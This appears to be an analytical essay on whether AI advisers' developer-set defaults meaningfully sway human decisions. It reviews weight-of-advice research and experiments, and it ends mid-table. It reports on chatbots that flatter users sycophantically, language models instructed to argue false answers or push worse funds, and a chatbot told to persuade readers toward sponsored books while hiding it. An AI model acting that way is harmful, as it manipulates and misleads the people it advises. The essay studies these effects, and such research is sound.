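# Is developer influence through the defaults of AI advisers overstated?

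## What do sceptics of developer influence deny?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults before making a decision themselves. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini serve as advisers, as do the in-house tools that some governments build on similar models. The company that develops a model has a large say in how it answers, including how blunt it is, which considerations it raises unasked, and when it recommends one option rather than laying out several. If millions of people take advice from a few systems, a few companies might influence decisions that nobody elected or hired them to make. Sceptics think this worry is exaggerated, and the dispute is mostly about how large the influence is.

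Much of the worry concerns government. The New Statesman (2026) reported "a quiet handing over of control" in the advice behind British government decisions, based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on algorithms and AI, gives more checkable detail. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. In response to a freedom of information request, his ministry said he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice agreed a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. But people can use chatbots heavily and be influenced only slightly, and neither source measures how much any decision changed.

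OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as the model's "best guess" behaviour when neither the user nor the business deploying the model has stated a preference. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published account of how Claude should behave, defines them in nearly the same way, as what Claude does without specific instructions. Both companies are describing behaviour they intend. To assess influence, we also have to count habits that training produced without anyone choosing them, because users encounter intended and unintended behaviour in the same answer.

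### From a default to a decision

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation that works on how the transition to advanced AI might go, contains an example that can illustrate the whole argument. An aide to a United States senator must write a memo recommending two or three priorities from a briefing on about a dozen health bills. The senator wants bills that can pass and positions that are popular in her state, where her seat is not very safe. The aide asks an AI adviser for its first reactions. In the note's recommended response, the adviser picks out the bills that fit those criteria, then separately flags a pandemic preparedness bill, which offers little political benefit but could matter enormously if another pandemic came. Of the existing chatbots tried for the note, a couple mentioned the bill's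 impact in passing.

The claim under dispute is a chain, and the example has every link of it:

1. A developer sets a default. Here, the adviser raises large benefits to society even when the user has not asked about them.
2. The default gives the advice a slant, meaning a consistent tilt towards one kind of option compared with what the user's own aims and the facts support. The pandemic bill comes out looking better than the senator's two criteria would make it.
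3. The aide gives the advice some weight, so the bill rises in the aide's own estimation.
4. The same slant recurs in other offices and over other bills.

One could object to the word "slant", because the recommended response tells the aide openly that the bill does not fit the criteria, and a senator who cares about pandemics but forgot to say so would consider it good advice to flag the bill. But a default like this has the same amount of influence whether or not one approves of it. It puts one class of option in front of every aide who asks, and another company could have chosen a different class, such as options that save taxpayers money.

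The simplest model of the third link treats the aide's conclusion as a weighted average:

final view = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

Here w is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice that the aide moves. It runs from 0, if the aide ignores the advice, to 1, if the aide adopts it. Experimenters can estimate it from people's answers before and after they see advice. Suppose the aide and the adviser each score, from 0 to 100, how much the pandemic bill deserves a place in the memo. The aide starts at 40. Without the slant, the adviser would give a score of 50, but the slant, b, adds 10 points, so the advice is 60. If w = 0.4, the aide ends at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48, compared with 44 after unslanted advice. The 4-point difference equals w × b and does not depend on where the aide started.

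Whether 4 points matter depends on how close the competition is for the last place in the memo. If the bill currently holding that place stands at 46, the pandemic bill gets in; if it stands at 60, the recommendation doesn't change. Suppose 1,000 aides face similar choices, and the favoured bill's distance from the cut-off varies evenly between 50 points below and 50 above. A push of 4 points changes about 40 memos, all in the same direction. If each aide had instead asked a different friend, and the friends' errors were just as large but as often against the bill as for it, about 40 memos would still have changed, but the changes would have roughly cancelled out. This is why the fourth link matters so much to people who worry about developers.

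The model holds w fixed, although an aide who notices a strange recommendation will probably trust the rest less, so a large slant can achieve less than a moderate one. It also assumes that the aide has a view before asking. Wildberger says he gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times, so it is hard to say what his "own view" would be. Finally, the model does not account for omissions. An aide cannot weigh the case for a bill if the adviser's summary leaves it out.

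### Where the four replies attach

Each of the sceptics' replies concerns the size of some later effect of the defaults. A sceptic can make any of these replies and still accept that developers set defaults and that those defaults have a slant.

Sceptics claim that people discount advice, giving it less weight (w) than its accuracy warrants, and sometimes override a recommendation after seeing it. If the aide's w is 0.1 rather than 0.4, the same slant moves the score by 1 point.

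Persuasion research bears on the product, w × b. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that fears about AI's effects on exposure and persuasion are "likely to outstrip reality" because most people will go on consuming little political news and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult. An aide who asks for advice on a memo is in a rather different position from a citizen who avoids the news. A small measured effect also already reflects any discounting that took place, so a sceptic who cites it and then reduces it further for discounting counts the discounting twice.

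To compare the AI with the human baseline, one subtracts the influence that human advisers would have had on the same decision. Without the AI, the aide would have asked a committee colleague or a lobbyist, and they have slants too. Suppose the colleague would have tilted towards the same bill by 8 points and carried the same weight of 0.4. The aide would then have been pushed 3.2 points anyway, and replacing the colleague with the AI adds only 0.8. Sceptics hold that the real figures are similar because human advisers share so much elite training and ideology. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the writer Dan Williams, who makes the related point that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models, a "technocratising force", move it back. If Williams is right, the net effect depends on what the AI replaces, since an aide who used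 to ring an expert hears much the same as before, while someone who used to rely on social media hears something new.

Competition and customer pressure reduce b itself. A company whose adviser kept pushing unwelcome bills would lose customers, or at least get complaints, and would make the adviser push less.

Because the weight w and the slant b multiply, replies that are each only half right can together shrink the effect a lot. Halving both the weight and the slant reduces the original 4 points to 1. A single reply may not be enough, because even with w at 0.1, a slant of 40 points still moves the score by 4.

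### The core counterargument

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give a careful recent statement of the competition reply, though they reject it. In *The importance of AI character*, a paper for Forethought, they use "character" to mean the stable dispositions that shape how an AI system handles ethically significant situations, including whatever its standing instructions and output filters contribute. They claim that character will have a very large effect on society because AI systems will become involved in almost all of the world's most important decisions. They ask readers to imagine such systems as the closest advisers of Gorbachev, Churchill or Deng Xiaoping when those leaders made their most consequential choices. They also argue that even where a single interaction has a modest effect, hundreds of millions of them could have an enormous one.

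The core counterargument to this, as they call it, is that differences in AI character will have only a marginal effect on outcomes because of two forces.

Sceptics deny that developers have much freedom to choose an AI adviser's character, and one reason they give is competition. They argue that the pursuit of profit, satisfied users, public approval and military power will determine which characters companies can offer. Competition may push all companies towards a narrow range of characters that are maximally helpful and perhaps sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user regardless of merit). Or it may push companies to let customers choose the character.

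The other force is human instruction. An adviser's character can make little difference to a task whose output anyone can verify. Users who have made up their minds will ignore an adviser's objections or tell it to behave differently, and many can bypass its dispositions altogether by rewriting its standing instructions, splitting up a task or training the model further.

MacAskill and Davidson illustrate the counterargument with an AI company's choice of how much computing power to give to alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) rather than to making its models more capable. Advice might nudge that choice. But a human will make it, probably even in a company that has automated everything else, and market forces and the leadership's priorities will influence it far more than the advice. On this view, humans also do not need to watch everything, since chief executives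 of large companies see a tiny fraction of what goes on and still constrain it through general guidance.

This is a claim about other parts of the chain as well as b. Customers who ignore objections have a low w. Characters made to order would make advisers slant in different directions, which would break the fourth link even if each adviser remained as slanted as before. The aide could also ask for a ranking based only on chance of passage and appeal in the state, which would remove most of the tilt for anyone who thought to do it.

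Forethought's note on advice contains a scripted version of the computing-power case. A senior OpenAI executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The adviser leans towards a meaningful increase for alignment and discloses that it is partly considering the benefits to society. The executive calls the alignment team's fears "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to present a minimal allocation. The adviser says it disagrees, then helps. One person wrote both parts, so the exchange is not evidence, but it fairly illustrates the outcome expected under the counterargument, in which the default works exactly as designed and the executive still does what they already intended.

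MacAskill and Davidson raise the counterargument to rebut it. They grant that the constraints considerably narrow the influence that character can have, but answer that these constraints are looser than they look. They argue from examples and do not estimate w or b. In several of the examples, an AI system refuses an order or alerts the authorities. These are cases of delegation rather than advice, because no separate human decision follows, so the argument could hold for them but not for the Senate aide.

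### Questions the debate runs together

A sceptic and a critic may both be right if the sceptic is thinking of a single memo and the critic of a thousand. Anthropic acknowledges this difference, writing that because so many people send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and that Claude nudging people towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one individual doing the same. This is a statement of the fourth link by a company with strong reason to play it down, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

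Repetition can also influence a single person. Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, and colleagues found that accurate chatbot answers to historical questions shifted people's opinions even though nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study, Karell calls the effects modest and conjectures that they "could compound" for frequent users. AlgorithmWatch also warns that when officials prompt chatbots in similar ways, their apparent consensus may come from the chatbots' answers converging. For example, a senator may mistake the same chatbot recommendation, passed on by three staff members, for three independent opinions.

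Total influence can also be large when influence net of the human baseline is small. AlgorithmWatch openly sets aside whether chatbots bring anything new into government, arguing that bias and opaque influence were always risks there and that new technology ought to reduce them. This is a sensible choice for a group that wants safeguards, but it means that its findings cannot settle whether the net change is small.

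Sceptics may also deny intent. The product w × b is the same whether or not anyone intended the slant, but the remedies differ. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* describes the most troubling deliberate case, in which a company uses supposedly public-spirited defaults to steer opinion on its own regulation. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, the standing instructions in its own products, to compromise objectivity intentionally. That promise does not cover unintended slants, and OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with its published rules. Karell's team attributes the effect it found to unintended biases.

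The last confusion is between the influence of an AI and the influence of its developer. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to two German politicians' offices about AI regulation, each with a verdict on where the evidence points. The verdict favoured strong regulation in the reply to the centre-left office and caution in the reply to the centre-right office, both with medium confidence. (The offices' emails also voiced opposite worries, so the party label may not have caused the difference, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes elsewhere had no such effect.) An official who relied on either reply would have been influenced by the AI, but this would not have advanced any view of the developer's, because the verdict changed with the addressee.

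AlgorithmWatch's other example is the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the published figures, and it matched the one that several chatbots gave when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove a connection. If there was a connection, no single company's default explains it, because chatbots from different companies gave the same formula. The chatbots also warned that the formula was simplistic and risky, but the warning seems to have had no effect.

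## How heavily do people weigh advice, and do they discount AI more?

Sceptics who say that people discount advice are making a claim about w, the weight of advice, and psychologists have been measuring w since the 1990s. Their standard method, the judge-advisor experiment, has three steps:

1. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate alone, for instance of the number of objects in a jar.
2. The judge sees an adviser's estimate of the same number.
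3. The judge gives a final estimate, and is free to stick with the first one.

Rearranging the weighted average from the Senate example gives w from these three numbers:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who guesses 100 objects, sees advice of 160 and settles on 124 has moved 24 out of a possible 60, so w = 24/60 = 0.4.

Averages of w are a little high because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) also note in *Seeing Things Differently* that individual weights typically cluster at 0 and 1, because many people either ignore advice or adopt it completely. An average of 0.4 may therefore describe few of the people behind it. This clustering doesn't change total influence. If 400 of the 1,000 aides in the earlier example adopt the adviser's score outright and 600 ignore it, a 10-point slant changes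 about 40 memos, the same number as when every aide moves 40% of the way.

### What weight would be right?

A weight of 0.4 is discounting only if the advice deserved more. Suppose that the judge and the adviser are each right on average, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing the judge guessed too high tells you nothing about the adviser. Let V_own and V_adviser be the variances of their errors, meaning the average squared error of each. The final estimate then has an error variance of

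(1 − w)² × V_own + w² × V_adviser

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which happens when (1 − w) × V_own = w × V_adviser, or

best w = V_own / (V_own + V_adviser)

When an adviser and the person they advise are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, and averaging the two estimates halves the error variance. A more accurate adviser should get more than half the weight.

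Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) use the same rule in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* to model how people combine advice with what they already believe. The variances in their model are the ones the decision-maker perceives, so a person can apply the rule correctly and still discount a good adviser by underrating the adviser or overrating themselves.

The formula assumes that the adviser has no slant. A slant of b points adds b² to the adviser's average squared error, so someone who knows the size of the slant but not its direction should give the advice a weight of V_own / (V_own + V_adviser + b²). If the judge and the adviser both typically err by 20 points (a variance of 400) and the slant is 10 points, the best weight falls from 0.5 to 400/900, or about 0.44. A single user therefore has little reason to trust the advice less, because the slant is small compared with the adviser's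 ordinary noise. The slant matters across thousands of users because averaging their results removes the noise but leaves the slant.

### The average weight, and who it favours

A meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 participants, puts the average weight at 0.39. The weight depends on how experimenters describe the adviser:

| Description of the adviser | Average weight of advice |
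|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 0.37 |
| High quality | 0.48 |

All three figures are below one half, as sceptics can point out, but the discount is modest. Compared with equal weighting, an average weight of 0.39 cuts the adviser's influence by about a fifth, so a 10-point slant moves the final estimate by 3.9 points rather than 5. Signs of publication bias in the meta-analysis suggest that the true average may be lower, but even when experimenters describe the adviser as poor, people still move about a third of the way towards its advice.

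Critics can point to the rise in w from 0.37 to 0.48. Developer influence depends on w itself, since w multiplies the slant whatever the ideal weight would have been. Sceptics could fairly reply that 0.48 is still discounting, and perhaps worse discounting, because an expert deserves much more than half the weight. That matters for whether people use expert advice well, but an adviser with a reputation for quality still moves people further than one without.

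The weight people give advice also depends on the type of question. When experimenters described the adviser neutrally, judges gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. The Senate aide's decision about which health bills to recommend is much closer to the second type. But in all of these experiments judges made numerical estimates, and in most they dealt with an anonymous adviser through a computer. Hardly any involved a conversation in which the adviser could answer objections.

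### Do people discount machines more than humans?

For some years, the best-known answer was that people do discount AI advice more than human advice. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms human judgment. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines as being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Also in 2019, Castelo and colleagues found that aversion depends on the task. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarizes their finding as stronger aversion for subjective tasks that seem to call for human insight.

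Later reviews have mostly tried to identify when each reaction occurs. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers showed a slight aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They regard this aversion as strongly dependent on context, quick to change and often a product of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, proposes that the reaction depends on how capable the AI seems and how much the task calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's summary of that work reports that, across more than 160 studies, people favoured AI where they thought it more capable than humans and the task needed no personalisation, as in forecasting a product's sales.

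Reviews of this kind largely measure which source people say they would prefer. Himmelstein and Budescu, in a 2023 paper that Kumar and colleagues cite, found that a preference for human or algorithmic forecasts does not predict whether or how people use them. A sceptic who wants to show that people discount AI therefore needs evidence on how far AI advice changes their judgments.

Kumar and colleagues showed 275 people pictures of jars containing cylinders, disks or spheres, asked for an estimate, and then revealed an adviser's estimate along with the angle from which the adviser had seen the jar. They told 200 participants that the adviser was human and 75 that it was an AI, but all the advice came from people in an earlier experiment. Across the three shapes, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 to 0.39 when they were told it came from a human, and 0.46 to 0.49 when they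 were told it came from an AI. Since the advice came from the same pool, the label probably accounts for the gap, and it would raise the effect of a 10-point slant from about 3.9 points to about 4.8.

Participants still gave advice from both kinds of adviser less weight than would have minimised their errors, though they discounted AI advice less. They sensibly gave more weight to an adviser with a better view of the jar, but they could do this because they could see the adviser's angle and had a fair idea of which angles help. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bill has no comparable knowledge of what the chatbot's answer is based on.

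Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game in which 69 people, taking part for a university course, acted as city managers. In a typical round, they predicted the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, saw a recommendation, and then gave a final forecast. Each recommendation was labelled as coming from enterprise AI (a decision-support system belonging to the city), personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Pooling everyone's forecasts, they estimated that people gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 when it was labelled enterprise AI and 0.55 when it was labelled personal AI or human expert.

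That ranking is weak evidence, because the plausible range for enterprise AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79, each label appeared in only two rounds, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Averaging each person's weights first, and then averaging across people, reverses the ranking, with 0.38 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The pooled method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Its higher figures may therefore mean that people moved proportionally further when the gap was large, which would be evidence against the idea that large slants defeat themselves. They may also just mean that people whose first forecasts were far off knew they were unsure. Neither method gives good evidence that people in this game discounted AI much more than a human expert.

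Participants in the game who saw recommendations from both AI systems gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.28 to personal AI in their final forecasts. With those weights, a 10-point slant in the enterprise system alone would shift the forecast by 3.7 points, while the same slant in both systems would shift it by 6.5, so a second opinion from another AI helps only if that AI leans differently.

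The second result supports the sceptics more. In some rounds participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in only 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 people never obtained it. Unread advice has a weight of zero, so average influence is the share of people who consult the adviser multiplied by w × b. Estimates of w from experiments that show everyone the advice leave out that share. However, asking a chatbot that is already open takes less effort than typing a ten-character code within a time limit.

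### Do people discount bad advice more than good advice?

Discounting advice by about a fifth would protect people far better if they mainly discounted bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. People in the first two experiments got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an answer the researchers had assigned.

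In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt very unsure about. On that question, 95% of students whose assistant had always been right switched their answer, compared with 80% of those with a half-accurate assistant and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance alone. Feedback clearly lowered reliance on the bad assistant, but most students still followed it after seeing it give four wrong answers in a row. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at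 only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers. The gap disappeared, with the three groups switching 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so four wrong answers in a row did not make students noticeably less likely to switch.

These students may have had no real opinion on the final question, and so no reason to resist the advice. The third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used as its final question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). It also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, the previously accurate assistant persuaded 67% of students to adopt the wrong answer, and the previously inaccurate one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded 38% and the one that had been wrong every time persuaded 48%, a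 difference that could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, some students received only a statement of the assistant's answer, without a conversation. This persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Most of the older research on w also used advice without a conversation, so its averages may understate the weight people give to an adviser that argues for its answer.

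The fourth experiment, on American adults recruited online, compared a language model with human advisers and gave feedback throughout. Overall, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. On the final question, having a perfect record instead of a mixed one raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%, but raised the humans' only from 45% to 51%. The human advisers were other participants, arguing for sides that the researchers had assigned at random, often on subjects they knew little about. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether people would trust a chatbot over a committee colleague who knows health policy.

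The table collects the results for the final question in all the conversations with a language model:

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | High, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
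| 4 | High, correct for about half | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Even without feedback, students were persuaded more often by correct answers than by wrong ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Students resisted many of the false answers but trusted the assistant just as much in the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better at resisting, but self-rated expertise in the subject did not help.

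Trust also began high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the model in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had a track record. This counts against sceptics who expect wariness of an unfamiliar machine to keep w low until the machine earns more trust.

These percentages measure instructed persuasion rather than the effect of a default, because the model was told to win the argument. In the final conversation it always disagreed, which left the most room for beliefs to move. The first three experiments used students at one American university. Nobody was paid for accuracy, and the researchers measured beliefs straight after each conversation. Choices involving money may turn out differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that donations did not change even though people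 rated the AI more trustworthy than a human adviser. The difference between the feedback and no-feedback conditions is more reliable than the absolute levels, because the assistants had the same instructions in both. But the evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback comes entirely from the students.

If that contrast holds more widely, people discount advice according to its quality only where they can see the errors. A user who asks a chatbot for code can run it to see whether it works. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial or career advice may come too late to learn from, that a failed business decision can have many causes, and that some political and historical questions never get a decisive answer. What belongs in the aide's memo is a question of this last kind. If the memo includes the pandemic preparedness bill and no pandemic comes, that hardly shows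 that including it was a mistake.

Feedback can also increase a developer's influence. In the third experiment, students who saw that their assistant had been right four times were the most likely to accept a wrong answer from it that they had confidently rejected. Of these students, 67% did so, compared with 38% of those whose assistant was just as accurate but who never had this confirmed. Users of a real AI adviser may well come to trust it on facts, arithmetic and code, where they can check its answers, and then extend that trust to its advice about priorities, which they can't check.

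A slant is harder to spot than the errors in these experiments, which were clearly wrong answers to questions with known answers. A default that adds 10 points to one class of bill produces a memo that looks as reasonable as any other. Even students who noticed that the assistant had failed four times thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as an instruction to mislead them. Someone would have to compare the advice given in many offices to find a slant, but an aide sees only the advice given in their own office.

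## Do people and officials override AI advice when something is at stake?

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. Sceptics can reasonably expect people to take more care when a decision costs them money, and their best evidence comes from Maier and colleagues. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. They promised to pay out the prize as the winner had chosen. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 420 of the 572 participants made the decision, and the rest served as the human advisers.

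People thought much better of ChatGPT than of the human advisers. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, against 4.4 for the humans, and found its advice more convincing. They also got a lot more of it, 525 words per conversation against 65. But their donations hardly differed:

| | ChatGPT | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
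| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

The differences in the first row could all be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out the kind of influence critics worry about. Based on the reported test statistic, the true effect of ChatGPT compared with no advice could plausibly be anything from a £10 fall in donations to a £1 rise. The slant in the Senate example moved the aide's view by 4 points out of 100, which would be about £4 here.

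The comparison between ChatGPT and the human advisers is more precise, because the researchers could adjust for the donation each person had in mind before the conversation. They still found no difference between the two. Those intended amounts account for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations, so people mostly gave what they had already planned to give.

### How much advice was there to override?

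Maier and colleagues also gave the model the donation decision outside any conversation, asking it to answer either as a participant or as an adviser. It gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts in each role. In conversation with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The researchers suggest that the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same pool of participants, whereas the model came to resemble them by accommodating their point of view.

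The null result is better evidence that the slant b was small than that people discount or override what an AI tells them. Suppose someone is inclined to give £30 and gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the average in judge-advisor experiments. Advice to donate all £97 would raise their donation by 0.39 × 67, or about £26. Advice to donate £36.70 would raise it by 0.39 × 6.7, or about £2.60, which this experiment could easily have missed. Donations could therefore have stayed flat even if people gave the advice an ordinary weight.

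A small b still supports the sceptics' case. Any slant towards each user's existing views mostly cancels out across a population, although it may make each user more confident in those views.

However, the developer also influences how far an adviser accommodates its users. Maier and colleagues tested one model with one neutral set of instructions, which described the lottery and asked the model to stay on the subject. A model trained to accommodate users less might make suggestions closer to £97, and this experiment didn't test how people would respond to those.

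The model may also have accommodated people so readily because there is no correct amount to give to charity. Money management has more of a standard answer, and AI advisers seem to stick to it. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would put to a chatbot about saving and investing. They then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash every year. With GPT-5.2, over 99% of the simulated people ended up owning shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly all of those over 30 had sizeable savings, whereas many of the real respondents had little saved. The two models gave similar advice, and following it would have changed most people's habits.

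The wording of a question and the user's stated sex still affected how much the model recommended putting into shares. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to questions that did not reveal the writer's sex. They estimated that two-thirds of the gap between the advice to men and to women came from differences in the questions men and women wrote, and one-third from the model answering the same question differently depending on the stated sex. Accommodation therefore explains much of the variation in the advice, but some of that variation comes from the model. The study measured only what the models recommended, since nobody had to act on the advice.

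A much broader experiment suggests that people do act on advice from a chatbot that tends to agree with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 settings, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Some decided alone, and others first talked to a chatbot, usually after a message that included their leaning. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more considerations for their side than against it. The conversations still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts they surveyed had not expected. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. The shift was weaker when they told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning.

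This result also suggests another explanation for the flat donations. If people who plan to give nothing give a little more after a conversation, and people who plan to give everything give a little less, the average can stay the same even though many decisions have changed. A developer can move the average only if the advice changes donations more in one direction than in the other.

Other researchers have found that agreeable advice entrenches people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help, an unmodified chatbot was indistinguishable from one told to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. Neither gave users the examples that would have corrected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found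 that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions. They also report that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that the human answers in that comparison came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue, but their own comparison with ordinary participants also shows a large gap. Agreement can leave people where they started or push them further, apparently depending on how much new information comes with it.

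### What happens when the adviser takes a side?

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice that did not accommodate. Participants chose how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Since both funds grow at the same rate, the better one is whichever has the larger value of

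(contribution − fee per contribution) × (1 − final fee)

For someone who invests 100 units each time, this comes to 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for fund B. For someone who invests 45, it comes to 39.1 for fund A and 37.8 for fund B. Fund A is better for contributions below about 67 and fund B for contributions above that, whatever the index does. One of the two choices is therefore a mistake, though most people would not see it at a glance.

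The researchers had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, promote either the better fund or the worse one to each investor. In a second version they presented it as the chatbot of the investor's bank. They also paid human advisers £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund:

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Gap |
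|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 pp |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 pp |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 pp |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 pp |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The drop was larger because most people would have chosen well without advice, so more of them could be led to a worse choice. If nobody moved against the advice, the chatbot changed the choices of about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen badly and about 46% of those who would have chosen well. Investors, like the students, resisted bad advice more than good advice, but not nearly enough to protect themselves.

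Of the investors who should have chosen fund B, 88% did so on their own, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues take this to mean that financial literacy alone may not protect people. They also raise the possibility that many of these investors simply picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. If so, the chatbot may have talked them out of a rule of thumb that happened to be right for them, rather than overcome a real understanding of the fees.

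Sceptics can fairly object that although the experiment paid real money, very little of it depended on the choice of fund. With the experiment's growth and exchange rates, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, whatever they had invested. Most investors sent the adviser just one message, which is reasonable for so small a sum. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, far more money was at stake for the winner, but the advice barely favoured any choice. Neither experiment combines high stakes with firm advice, so neither shows whether high stakes would make people resist it.

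The warning about the bank's interest also had no measurable benefit. Investors knew that a participant playing the bank would get a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose, but they did not know which fund earned it. By the formula for the best weight, a slant of unknown direction is little reason to trust advice less, so investors may have been fairly sensible not to react. A more specific warning might have helped more.

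Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tried a more specific warning. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one from a catalogue, in the belief that they would receive it. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models:

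| How readers met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

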